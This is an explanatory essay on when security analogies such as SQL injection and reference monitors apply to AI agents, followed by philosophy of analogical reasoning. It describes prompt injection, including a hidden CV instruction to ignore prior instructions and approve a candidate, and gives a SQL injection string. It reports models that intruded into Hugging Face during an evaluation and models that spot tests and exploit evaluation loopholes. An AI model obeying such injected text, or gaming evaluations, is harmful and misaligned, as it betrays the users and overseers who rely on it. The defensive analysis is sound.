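# When arguments by analogy from computer security transfer to AI safety

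## Programs, learned models and the arguments that compare them

Computer security is the study of keeping computer systems working as their owners want while other people try to subvert them. AI safety is a younger field that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm. People in AI safety often borrow from computer security, and much of this borrowing is argument by analogy, which infers that two things alike in some known respects are probably alike in a further one. The domain such an argument starts from is its source, here computer security, and the domain it reaches a conclusion about is its target, here AI systems.

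*Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, September 2022) makes one such argument. Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, abandoned a translation task because the text to translate contained an instruction to ignore the task. Willison named this prompt injection, a term that now covers any text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. Willison saw an "obvious parallel" in SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text separately, and Willison suggested that the solution to prompt injection might end up looking much the same.

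The source in this argument is a website that builds a database query by joining a stranger's text to a programmer's command, and the target is an application that builds a language model's prompt in the same way. Because of this similarity, the argument goes, separating the instructions from the stranger's text will fix the AI application as it fixed the website. Willison held this conclusion tentatively. He admitted he had no idea whether anyone could build the fix, and by April 2023 he had added a note calling it extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current models. Others still reason this way. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote that many security professionals assume the two attacks are conceptually similar, and he called the comparison dangerous.

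Critics and defenders of the analogy agree that databases and language models can both receive instructions and untrusted text joined into one input. They disagree about whether the database fix depends on something that a language model lacks. If it does, that is a critical disanalogy, which means a difference in a feature on which the source result depends. Comparing what a database and a language model each do with the text they receive helps to find such a difference.

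### Written rules and trained weights

A database engine is an ordinary program that follows rules written by programmers. Those rules include a formal grammar, which specifies exactly which strings are valid queries and what role each part of a query plays. The engine sorts a query into its parts before acting on it. One word is a command, another is a table name, and the characters between two quotation marks are a value, whatever they spell. If the engine does the wrong thing, someone can in principle find the line of code that caused it.

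A learned model gets its behaviour from training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts, gives the standard account. Today's models are neural networks, made of layers of simple connected units with a number, called a weight, on each connection. Developers feed the network examples, billions or trillions of them in the first stage, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. In a later stage, developers reward outputs that people prefer or that a computer can verify, and penalise others. Nobody writes a rule during training such as "translate what follows and disregard any orders inside it". A model may well behave that way, but it does so because of the weights that training produced, and no single weight corresponds to the rule.

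The input is different too. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent prepares text for a model. Software converts the text into tokens, integers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model then produces more tokens, one at a time, and software converts those back into text. No grammar separates instructions from quoted text in the incoming tokens. As David C puts it, there is only ever "next token". Willison (2022), in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, quotes another engineer's point that fixes for the older injection attacks work because those attacks exploit errors of syntax, whereas a prompt in plain English has no formal syntax to correct.

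Developers do label the parts of a prompt. In the interface that Bolin describes, every item has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority), and ordinary software attaches these labels exactly. But a server then combines the items into one prompt, and the model receives the labels as part of its input. Training determines how far a "system" label outweighs a "user" label, and nothing guarantees that the model will give the labels the weight the developers intended.

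A learned model also relies on ordinary programs. The code that multiplies its weights has ordinary bugs and runs on ordinary chips, so whatever security engineers know about code applies to it. Their methods are much less certain to apply to the behaviour that the weights encode.

### The parts of an agent

On its own, a language model only turns tokens into tokens. To open a file or send an email, it has to be part of an agent. Definitions of an agent vary in how fully they explain how it works. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent by its ability to plan, carry out tasks with many steps and interact with its environment, with little or no human oversight. This describes the whole agent fairly but doesn't specify which component acts. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts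 a definition from Willison that is more useful for security, in which an agent is a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal.

In Bolin's running example, a user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. An ordinary program on the user's machine sends the model a prompt containing the request, descriptions of the available tools, standing instructions and a few facts such as the current folder. The model returns tokens that spell out a request to run the command `cat README.md`, which displays the file. The program parses this request, runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model returns a message for the user instead of another tool request.

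So the model only produced text requesting the command, and a separate program ran it. Bolin calls that program the harness, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term scaffolding, and Pirch and colleagues call it the agent runtime, which is the clearest of the three names. Programmers wrote the runtime's code, which requires tool requests to be in an exact format and determines which ones are refused. An agent affects the world only through the runtime or some other ordinary program, such as a remote server that offers a search tool.

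This division between model and runtime matters because a borrowed security idea may work for the runtime and fail for the model. It is also easy to overlook. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment, and places both the instructions and the guardrails that the model operates under in the harness. One of its examples is a rule never to submit expenses without the user's confirmation. A developer could write that rule in the prompt, and a well-trained model would usually comply. The developer could instead write code that blocks every submission until the user clicks a button, which would enforce the rule whatever tokens the model emits.

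Codex's runtime confines shell commands to a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections a command can reach, and also adds a message to the prompt describing the sandbox. Deleting the message would not remove the sandbox, because the runtime enforces it. The sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, so tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that can read its user's files and email, keeps part of its security guidance in text files that the runtime passes to the model. Pirch and colleagues point out that such guidance works only if the model follows it, so later text can override it.

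### Four terms, and a phone app that wants the contacts

Security engineers have a vocabulary for deciding what a program may do when nobody fully trusts it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other institutions, applies that vocabulary to AI agents and uses Android's app permissions as one of its comparisons. A flashlight app that requests access to the phone's contact list can introduce the terms.

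The threat model is a statement of who might attack, what they can do and what the system has to protect. For the flashlight app, the attacker might be a dishonest maker whose app can run any code inside its own process and send any request to the operating system, but cannot rewrite the operating system. The system has to protect the contact list.

The security policy is a set of explicit rules for which actions and flows of information the system allows. One rule might be that an app may read the contacts only if the phone's owner has agreed. The operating system enforces the policy with a reference monitor, which checks every requested action against the policy and allows or refuses it. The monitor has to check every action, because if the phone also keeps a backup copy of the contacts in a folder that any app can open, a flashlight app could read them there without being checked.

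The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the security to hold: the monitor, the stored policy, the core of the operating system and the hardware underneath. "Trusted" means that the owner depends on these parts, whether or not they are reliable. The flashlight app is outside the trusted computing base, so the contacts stay private even if the app is buggy or malicious. A single bug in the monitor can expose them, which is why designers try to keep the trusted computing base small. Designers also have to account for the owner, who may tap "allow" without reading the question and expose the contacts even though every component worked correctly.

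*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies the comparison to agents by putting the model in the place of the flashlight app. The paper makes no assumption about how the model behaves and counts it as a possible attacker of the trusted computing base. The runtime's own checks and the operating system below them provide the protection. Pirch and colleagues instead compare the model to the human user of an operating system, the runtime to the kernel (the core program that controls access to the machine), and tools to the calls through which programs request services from the kernel. Both comparisons treat the model as something that should not be trusted.

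### Harm with and without an attacker

The meanings of "safety" and "security" overlap confusingly in discussions of AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers both criminals who use AI for cyberattacks and models that fabricate information under the heading of safety. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish the two by intent. Safety deals with harm that nobody meant to cause, and security deals with harm that an attacker causes on purpose. Their example of sending messages shows how much the choice of tool depends on whether the harm is intended.

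Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line. She attaches a checksum, *S* = CRC(*m*), so that Bob can detect errors. The checksum is a short number that anyone can compute from the message using a public formula. Bob applies the same formula to the message he receives, *m′*, and compares the result with *S*. If they differ, noise has changed something. With a 32-bit checksum, a thoroughly scrambled message has about a one in four billion chance of passing.

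If Eve intercepts the message and deliberately changes it, she can compute a new checksum for her version because she also knows the formula, and Bob's comparison will always succeed. To let Bob detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), where *k* is a secret key that only she and Bob hold. Bob's check looks almost the same as before, but Eve cannot compute the matching code without the key.

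The figure of one in four billion correctly described how often random damage slips past the check, but it was useless against Eve because she chose damage that would slip past. Much of the difference between safety engineering and security engineering is that a failure rate measured on ordinary faults does not carry over to faults that somebody has selected.

A misaligned model, which pursues an objective other than the one its developers intended, fits this scheme poorly. Lin and colleagues count misaligned objectives as a safety matter, which is correct by their definition because no person intends the harm. But if a capable model can reach its objective more easily by getting past a check, its failures will cluster where the check has gaps, much as Eve's alterations do, even though there is no human attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives some evidence of this, noting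 that it has become more common for models to tell test settings from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations.

A break-in in July 2026 is hard to classify as a security breach or an accident under a definition based on intent. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported that an autonomous agent had intruded into its systems through a malicious dataset. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI then said that its own models had driven the intrusion during an evaluation for which it had deliberately reduced their safeguards. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that no outside attacker was directing the models. The intrusion was a security breach for Hugging Face by any normal standard, but it was closer to an accident for OpenAI.

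*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* offers a practical way around the difficulty. Its requirements apply whether a forbidden action comes from an attacker's manipulation, a model's error or a misaligned objective, because a reference monitor checks the request regardless of its cause. This advantage extends only to harms that take the form of a request. When a chatbot gives a patient false medical advice, which is one of the safety failures Lin and colleagues list, there is no request for the monitor to check.

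### Other security ideas that people apply to AI

The database fix belongs to a larger stock of security ideas from which people argue about AI:

- Separation of instructions from data: databases receive commands and values apart from each other, and processors refuse to execute memory that a program has marked as data.
- Control-flow integrity: a running program follows only the jumps and calls in a graph that its builders fixed beforehand.
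- Access control and isolation: each component gets only the permissions that its task needs, and a sandbox contains the damage if it misbehaves.
- Memory safety: a program touches only memory it is entitled to, and only while it is entitled to it.
- Secure boot: each stage of a computer's start-up checks the digital signature of the next stage before running it.
- Testing and patching: engineers attack their own system, ideally with adaptive attacks, which they design with knowledge of the defence they mean to defeat, and then repair the code that let an attack through.
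- The security mindset: a habit of asking how someone could make a system fail, and of trusting only designs that rest on few assumptions.

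## What makes an argument by analogy good or bad

An argument by analogy has two premises: the source and target share certain known features, and the source has a further feature. Both premises can be true even if the target lacks the further feature. In Willison's argument about prompt injection, the further feature was the success of a particular fix. Philosophers have mostly studied older cases from physics, biology and mathematics, many of which were shown to be right or wrong long ago.

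The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), an article by the philosopher Paul Bartha, sets out such arguments in a two-column table that the philosopher of science Mary Hesse introduced in 1966. One of its examples is Thomas Reid's argument of 1785 that other planets may have inhabitants because they resemble the earth. For Mars, the table looks like this:

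| | Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarities | orbits the sun | orbits the sun |
| | has a moon | has moons |
| | turns on its axis | turns on its axis |
| | is subject to gravity | is subject to gravity |
| Inferred similarity | supports life | may support life |

Hesse distinguished horizontal relations, which run across this table, from vertical relations, which run down it. A horizontal relation is a similarity or difference between the two planets. A vertical relation connects two facts about the same planet, as when the sun's warmth keeps water liquid and so makes life possible. Reid's table has many horizontal relations but no stated vertical ones, and nothing in it connects a planet's spin or moons to life.

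In 1921, the economist John Maynard Keynes named the known similarities the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. Mars's smaller size belongs to the negative analogy. A third term, the neutral analogy, covers facts about the source that nobody has yet checked for in the target. In Reid's day, liquid water belonged to the neutral analogy. So did life, the conclusion of the argument, because an argument by analogy is only useful while its conclusion is still open.

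### Why counting similarities fails

Counting similarities is the natural way to grade an argument by analogy, but there is no principled way to do the count. John Stuart Mill held in 1843 that every resemblance adds some probability to the conclusion, unless we know it to be irrelevant. He reasoned that if two things agree on nine properties out of ten, the chance that they agree on the next one is 0.9. That figure depends on how we divide up the properties. "Orbits the sun" could be one property or several, depending on whether we list the distance, the period and the shape of the orbit separately. The person making the argument also chooses which properties to list. An advocate will list similarities and a critic will list differences, so the list is nothing like a random sample.

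Even when people agree on how many similarities two things share, some of those similarities give the conclusion no support. In 1964 the philosopher Peter Achinstein illustrated this by comparing the relation "has the same colour as" among swans with the relation "is congruent with" (has the same length as) among line segments. Every swan has the same colour as itself. If one swan matches a second in colour, the second matches the first, and if the second also matches a third, so does the first. Congruence between line segments has the same three properties. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would infer that congruent line segments do too. The three shared properties have nothing to do with why swans flock, so they don't support that inference.

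Differences can be as irrelevant as similarities. Someone who scored an analogy by adding a point for each similarity and subtracting one for each difference would first have to know which of them matter, and that depends on the subject and the particular conclusion.

### Hesse's three conditions

Hesse proposed three general conditions for an acceptable analogy in science. Each one excludes some bad arguments but also some good ones.

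Hesse required a material analogy, meaning that the two domains share observable similarities that people notice before they have any theory. For example, people knew from echoes and reflections that sound and light both bounce long before anyone could explain either. She contrasted this with formal analogy, where the two domains share only their mathematics. The same equation, for instance, describes an ideal fluid in a pipe, where the pressure difference equals the rate of flow times a constant, and current in a wire, where the voltage difference equals the current times a constant. The objection to Hesse's requirement is that formal analogies have a good record. Mathematicians use no other kind, and physicists have relied on them heavily.

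Her causal condition is that the feature carried over to the target must be causally connected, in the source, with the known similarities. This would reject Achinstein's swans and also Benjamin Franklin's 1749 prediction that pointed metal rods would attract lightning. Franklin listed twelve properties shared by lightning and the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including colour, a crooked path, noise and the power to melt metals. He knew that points attract the electrical fluid and inferred that they would attract lightning. He had no causal account linking the twelve properties to the thirteenth and knew only that they occurred together in the laboratory. The prediction was still reasonable, and Franklin was right to conclude "Let the experiment be made."

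Hesse's last condition is that no essential property or causal relation of the source is known to be absent from the target. For example, physicists once modelled the flow of heat on the flow of a fluid. A fluid is conserved, and Hesse held that the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not. But whether a difference is essential depends on what someone is trying to infer. Rectangles and boxes differ in their number of dimensions, which is a fundamental difference in geometry, yet results about rectangles are often a good guide to results about boxes.

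Despite these objections, Hesse's causal condition and her ban on essential differences improved on counting similarities, because under them an argument can list many similarities and still have no force.

### Gentner's systematicity and the cold of Mars

The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in 1983 that a feature is more likely to carry over to the target of an analogy if it belongs to a connected system of relations than if it is isolated. She called this the systematicity principle. The relations in such a system are linked by further relations. For example, "the attraction causes the planet to orbit" links the sun's attraction of the planet to the planet's orbit. On this view, an analogy that matches a connected system of causes and effects is better than one that matches separate facts.

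Reid's subject, life on other planets, provides a counterexample to the systematicity principle. Researchers have found microbes in frozen lakes in Antarctica, and the planetary scientist Christopher McKay argued in 1993 that simple life might therefore exist on Mars. Mars is very cold now but was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago. Antarctica matches present-day Mars more systematically than ancient Mars, because the match includes the cold and its effects. The principle therefore favours the argument for life on Mars today over the argument for life there in the past. This is backwards, because cold hinders life. The Antarctic microbes survive despite the cold, and a warmer Mars would have suited them better. Under the principle, a match between causes strengthens an analogy even when those causes hinder the result.

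Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, now describes systematicity as a preference that people show when they compare things, and says that the inferences they draw still need to be checked against what is known of the target. The Mars case doesn't undermine that psychological claim, but it is evidence against using the principle to decide which analogies to believe.

Gentner also reports an experiment in which researchers asked people to persuade someone about a situation that resembled the plot of a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also looked like the film on the surface, 70% of participants thought of the film and used it, compared with 30% when only the underlying structure matched. The analogies that come to mind most easily are therefore biased towards things that look alike.

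### Bartha's two conditions

Bartha's own theory, from his 2010 book *By Parallel Reasoning*, starts with the vertical relations. It has two conditions:

- Prior association: in the source, there must be a clear connection between the known similarities and the feature to be inferred. The connection may be a cause, a proof, a function or a statistical regularity.
- Potential for generalization: a connection of that kind must have some chance of holding in the target too, which rules out any known critical disanalogy.

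For example, of all rectangles with a fixed perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, of all boxes whose edges have a fixed total length, the cube should have the largest volume. *Norton’s material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) begins with the proof for rectangles. If the sides are *x* and *y*, a fixed perimeter means that *x* + *y* = *c* for some constant *c*, so the area is *x*(*c* − *x*). By calculus, the area is largest when *x* = *c*/2, which makes both sides equal.

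The proof relies on three critical features: a formula for area, a fixed sum of sides and a test for finding a maximum. Each has a counterpart in three dimensions. A box with sides *x*, *y* and *z* has volume *xyz*, its sides have a fixed sum, and calculus has a similar test for functions of two variables. The conjecture about cubes, which happens to be true, is therefore a good one even though the extra dimension is a large difference.

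An argument passes Bartha's test only if at least one critical feature is known to hold in the target and none is known to fail there. This is a low bar, and it worried Easwaran, who reviewed *By Parallel Reasoning*, for much of the book. He was reassured mainly by an argument about buying a used car. Suppose a buyer who is seriously considering a red 2006 Toyota Prius hears of another car and learns only that it is a red Toyota. Nothing she knows rules it out, so she should keep it on her list, which commits her only to taking a closer look. A good analogy likewise commits a scientist only to looking more closely at its conclusion.

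A drawback of the low bar is that the test gets easier to pass the less anyone knows about the target, because it is harder to name a critical feature that the target lacks. Bartha can tolerate this because his conclusion is so modest. Someone who wants a stronger conclusion has to check the remaining critical features.

Easwaran describes how later discoveries affected Reid's argument. Liquid water and an atmosphere seem essential to life on earth, so the analogy lost much of its force when astronomers found that Mars lacked both. It recovered some when they learned that Mars had had both several billion years ago. The entry for moons in Reid's table, which had looked irrelevant, also turned out to be worth investigating. One conjecture is that life on earth began in tide pools. If it did, the moon matters, and the moons of Mars may be a critical disanalogy because they are too small to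 have raised tides.

### Norton's local facts

John Norton, another philosopher of science, argues in *The Material Theory of Induction*, which he had posted in draft by 2018, that no general schema separates good analogies from bad ones. Philosophers keep adding conditions to exclude known failures, but other bad analogies still meet them. For example, nineteenth-century physicists reasoned that light, being a wave like sound, must travel through a medium as sound travels through air. There was a causal connection in the source, since air does carry sound, but no such medium exists for light.

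Norton argues instead that a good analogy rests on a particular fact that is true of both domains, which he calls the fact of analogy. This fact differs from case to case. His clearest example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon in 1610. Through his telescope, Galileo watched the boundary between light and dark move across the moon's surface. Bright points appeared in the dark region ahead of the boundary, grew, and then merged with the lit area. The same thing happens on earth at dawn, when sunlight reaches mountain peaks before it reaches the plains below.

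Straight rays of sunlight cast the shadows on both the earth and the moon, and this shared fact let Galileo use geometry to calculate the heights of the moon's peaks. A ray that grazes the moon at the boundary between light and dark and then reaches a peak forms one side of a right-angled triangle. If *r* is the moon's radius, *d* the distance from the boundary to the peak and *h* the peak's height, then (*r* + *h*)² = *r*² + *d*². Some peaks lit up at more than a twentieth of the moon's diameter from the boundary, and Galileo calculated that the tallest was about four miles high.

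This argument depends little on the earth. Galileo could instead have compared the moon to a person's head turning towards a lantern, where the tip of the nose lights up before the rest of the face. The uncertain step was deciding that the dark patches on the moon were shadows, which he inferred from the way they moved. The moon also has large depressions that resemble the earth's seas, but inferring that they hold water would have failed, because shadows show only the shape of the ground, not what fills it.

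So one comparison can support some conclusions and not others, and Norton gives a more recent example. In the 1930s physicists modelled the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid. Surface tension holds a drop together, and a hard enough knock will split it. The model implied that a nucleus becomes unstable when the square of its number of protons, divided by its total number of protons and neutrons, reaches about 42. For the common form of uranium this is 92²/238, or about 35.5, which is close enough to explain why uranium is prone to fission. The same model predicted the energy levels of excited nuclei badly. In their treatise on nuclear physics, John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf listed the similarities and differences between drops and nuclei, then tested the model's predictions against measurements instead of weighing one list against the other.

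### When nobody knows the shared fact

Galileo understood shadows before he looked at the moon. People making analogies often lack such knowledge, which makes the advice to find the shared fact hard to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Norton's theory provides no useful criteria for most analogical arguments.

Bartha develops this objection in his 2020 reply to Norton, arguing that the shared fact is often the goal of the reasoning, not its starting point. Hydrogen gives off light only at certain frequencies, and several nineteenth-century physicists suspected that atoms vibrate like tuning forks or violin strings. If they did, the frequencies should stand in whole-number ratios, so the physicists searched for such ratios. They had no independent evidence that atoms behave like tuning forks, because that was what they hoped to find out. On Norton's theory, they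 had no warrant for the idea. Bartha thinks it was reasonable to pursue until the evidence went against it, which eventually happened. The example of rectangles and boxes makes the same point with a conjecture that turned out to be true. A mathematician can see that the conjecture about cubes is promising without knowing the general theorem that covers every number of dimensions.

Norton (2020), in *Author's responses*, accepts much of this. He says that he set out to explain what justifies an analogical inference, not how scientists discover good analogies. The shared fact can justify the inference even if the scientist is unable to state it, much as people can reason validly without having studied logic. But the fact has to be true. Atoms do not vibrate like tuning forks, so the inference to whole-number ratios was a fallacy, and Norton accepts that verdict. In a further set of replies,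 Norton (2026) still holds that background facts warrant inductive inferences.

The two positions are closer than they look, because Bartha describes when to investigate an analogy and Norton describes when to rely on the result. A physicist who can quickly test the conclusion with a spectrometer needs to meet only Bartha's standard. Someone about to entrust a company's email to a borrowed defence should look for the true fact that Norton requires. That requirement is easier to meet in computer security than in physics, at least on the source side. Engineers designed the security mechanisms and can usually explain exactly why they work, so almost all the uncertainty is about the target.

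### The extrapolator's circle

If we have to know the target well before we can trust the analogy, it is unclear what the analogy adds. Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about carrying results from one population to another. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi 2019) gives a schematic example in which *X* causes *Z*, and *Z* causes *Y*, in one population. To find out whether *X* causes *Y* in a second population, we check whether the same chain exists there. If we find that it does, we have our answer, and the first population is redundant.

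Steel's solution is to check only part of the chain. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott retells Steel's main example, aflatoxins, which are poisons from mould on spoiled food. They cause cancer in rats, but researchers did not find this effect in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins get more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which itself causes liver cancer. Researchers could not ethically feed aflatoxins to volunteers, so they needed to know whether humans are more like rats or mice.

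The researchers compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase of metabolism is similar in all three, but in the second phase mice detoxify the poison very effectively, while rats and humans do not. Human cells in the laboratory also developed a kind of genetic mutation that the researchers had seen in living rats. The rat was therefore the better guide. To reach this conclusion, the researchers compared the stages where a difference would have changed the answer, which they had identified from the rats and mice. They did not follow the whole process from exposure to tumour in a human being.

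This is a good reply to the circle, but it has limits. Khosrowi points out that it works best when the effect has already appeared in the target and the question is what caused it, as with liver cancer in people exposed to aflatoxins. It helps much less in predicting the effect of something nobody has tried, because much of the relevant mechanism may become observable only afterwards. Borrowing a defence for AI systems usually requires this harder kind of prediction. Developers do have one advantage over toxicologists, because they can build the defence and attack it as often as they like.

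### Three strengths of conclusion

Some of the disagreement about analogies comes from people drawing conclusions of different strength from the same comparison.

The weakest conclusion an argument by analogy can support is that an idea is worth trying. Bartha's test is designed to support only this conclusion. The tuning-fork theory of atoms was worth trying in this sense, and when it failed, the harm was limited to some wasted research.

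A stronger conclusion is that a claim is plausible, meaning there is some reason to believe it before anyone has tested it thoroughly. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that philosophers also use "plausible" for the weaker conclusion.) In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds with a chemical structure similar to morphine's, hoping they would relieve spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect that researchers had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that meperidine might be a narcotic as well. He already had evidence from the target of the analogy, meperidine itself, but tests were still necessary because nobody knew all the factors that might matter. Tests on animals and eventually on people showed that the drug is an effective painkiller.

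The strongest conclusion an argument by analogy can support is a guarantee that, under stated conditions, a result never fails. This requires knowing that everything the result depends on is the same in both domains. Suppose a car's value to a certain buyer depends only on its age, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history. Two cars that match on all six must then have the same value to her, so knowing the value of one gives the value of the other. This inference is certain only if the list is complete. If she also cares about smell, and nobody has checked whether the cars smell the same, their values may differ.

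Guarantees are the hardest thing to borrow from computer security, because a single unmet assumption breaks a proof, while a plausible claim can survive a few differences between source and target. Guarantees are also what people most want from the field. For example, a message authentication code is valuable because an attacker cannot forge it, and a code that only seemed likely to stop an attacker would be much less useful to copy.

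### Four questions to ask

The following questions turn all this into a procedure for security analogies:

1. What fact makes the mechanism work in the source?
2. Does that fact hold in the target?
3. Which part of the AI system is the target?
4. How strong is the conclusion?

These questions are this reference's application of Bartha and Norton, neither of whom proposed them for computer security. Asking what makes the mechanism work helps identify Bartha's prior association. Asking whether the fact holds in the target helps find a critical disanalogy or, if there is none, Norton's shared fact. The question about parts is included because an agent contains both a learned model and ordinary programs, so a fact can be true of one and false of the other. The answer to the last question determines how much checking the others need.

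An engineering example from *The Material Theory of Induction* can serve as a test case, with a tube of flowing gas in place of the AI system. Hot gas passing through a cool tube, as in a steam engine's boiler, loses momentum to friction with the wall and heat to the cooler metal. Engineers can easily measure the momentum loss as a drop in pressure along the tube, but the heat loss is much harder to measure. They use the Reynolds analogy to infer the heat loss from the friction.

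The source of the analogy is the transfer of momentum. In fast, turbulent flow, eddies transfer momentum by carrying fast-moving gas from the middle of the tube to the wall, where the gas slows down. The target is the transfer of heat, which seems to work the same way because the gas is hot as well as fast.

If the eddies carry both momentum and heat, a simple equation connects friction to heat transfer. Assume that each quantity reaches a given area of wall at a rate *K* times the difference between its average concentration in the gas and its concentration at the wall. Engineers describe friction by a number *f*, calculated from the pressure drop, and heat transfer by another number, *St*. For gas moving at average speed *v*, *K* is *fv*/8 for momentum and *St* × *v* for heat. Setting the two equal gives *f*/8 = *St*. An engineer who has measured the pressure drop can then calculate the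 heat loss without measuring it.

The question about parts shows where the analogy is weak. Even in turbulent flow, the fluid right next to the wall moves in a smooth layer without eddies. Momentum crosses that layer by viscosity and heat crosses it by conduction, two different processes that run at similar rates in gases but at very different rates in most liquids. The fact that supports the analogy therefore holds in the middle of the tube but not in this layer, which heat and momentum must cross to reach the wall.

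The analogy was clearly worth trying, and its equation gives a plausible rough estimate for turbulent gases. But measurements show that the equation is a fairly poor approximation even for these, and that it fails for liquids and for any fluid in smooth flow. An engineer might reasonably use it for a first sketch of a gas boiler, but not to design an oil cooler.

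## The boundary between instructions and data

In 2022 Willison hoped that the fix for SQL injection would also work for prompt injection. To judge whether it could, we need to know why it works on a database, where it stops every SQL injection attack, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

### SQL injection and parameterised queries

Suppose a recruitment website lets applicants check their progress by typing in a surname. The programmer builds the database query by putting the surname between two quotation marks:

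`SELECT status FROM applications WHERE surname = '` + surname + `'`

For Okafor, the query ends in `surname = 'Okafor'` and the database returns the status of anyone with that name. Now somebody types `x' OR '1'='1` instead. The query becomes:

`SELECT status FROM applications WHERE surname = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

The visitor's first quotation mark closes the value early, so the database treats `OR` as part of the command. Since '1' always equals '1', the condition is true for every row and the visitor sees everyone's status. An honest applicant named O'Brien can trigger the same bug, because the apostrophe in the name also closes the value early, and gets an error message.

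A parameterised query sends the command and the surname separately:

1. The program sends `SELECT status FROM applications WHERE surname = ?`, in which the question mark reserves a slot for a value.
2. The database engine parses this text and works out which table to read and which column to compare with the slot.
3. The program sends the surname, and the engine puts it in the slot without parsing it.
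4. The engine compares the contents of the slot with each surname in the table.

The engine now treats the attacker's string as a surname, which matches nobody. It treats any other string the same way, because it settles the structure of the query before the surname arrives and never parses the surname. The surname still affects the answer, as it should, but only by determining which rows match.

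This guarantee holds only if the engine has no relevant bugs and the programmer uses parameters everywhere. A slot can hold only a value, so a site that lets visitors choose which column to sort by needs some other check, such as a fixed list of permitted columns. Within those limits, the argument covers all inputs and doesn't depend on a list of known attacks.

### Memory that holds code or data, but not both

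Processors have a similar problem. Machine code and data are both bytes in memory, and a processor runs whatever bytes are at the address in its program counter. In a classic buffer overflow, an attacker sends a program more text than it has set aside room for. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory, including an address that the processor will soon jump to. The new address points to machine code that the attacker hid in the text.

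Write-xor-execute memory prevents that final jump. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains, the hardware lets an operating system mark a region of memory as writable or executable, but not both. Input has to be stored in writable memory, which is therefore not executable. The processor checks the mark whenever it fetches an instruction, regardless of what the bytes are.

Attackers responded to write-xor-execute by jumping to useful code already in the program, which it allows. It also protects only machine code. A database engine that acts on an injected `OR '1'='1'` is running exactly the machine code its programmers wrote, and the processor treats the injected SQL as data. Prompt injection gets past the hardware in the same way, because the text that misdirects a language model never runs as machine code. Every layer that interprets its input therefore needs its own separation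 between instructions and data.

### An untrusted CV and the NCSC's argument

David C gives the example of a recruitment system that uses a language model to score CVs against the employer's requirements. One candidate has hidden a sentence in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

The recruitment software extracts all the text of the CV, including the sentence, even if it is in white type on a white background. It then appends this text to the employer's instruction and passes the whole prompt to the model. The database engine had finished interpreting its command before it received the surname, but the model has no separate stage for interpreting the instruction. It works out the task and the contents of the CV in one computation, and any token in the prompt can influence both.

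David C's argument that the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous has four premises:

1. SQL injection happens when a system handles data as an instruction, as do buffer overflows and cross-site scripting (in which a web page runs a stranger's code).
2. In all these systems, instructions and data differ in how the system processes them. A database engine carries out an instruction, whereas it stores a value or uses it in a query.
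3. The successful fixes enforce this difference, so that the engine can never interpret the input as an instruction.
4. A language model makes no such distinction, because all it does is predict the next token from the text so far.

He concludes that developers may never be able to stop prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. The comparison is dangerous because it leads them to expect a complete fix and to build systems that are safe only if one exists. He would rather they treat the model as "inherently confusable" and limit the damage that a confused model can do.

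He writes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated", and a little later argues that the risk cannot be mitigated at all. His premises support only the first, weaker claim. They show that the database fix depends on something a language model lacks, which is a critical disanalogy for that fix, but they don't show that no other fix is possible.

David C also draws an analogy with SQL injection. He says attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases but few had protected them, and that safer defaults became normal only after a decade of breaches. He fears the same will happen with AI applications. This analogy is about developers adopting a technology before they learn to defend it, so it can hold even though databases and language models work very differently.

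### Is there really no boundary in a model?

The premise that a model makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data is correct for standard architectures. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) tested nine language models and noted that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating them. Role labels and delimiters do not supply one. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes them as useful engineering that falls short of "a hard security boundary".

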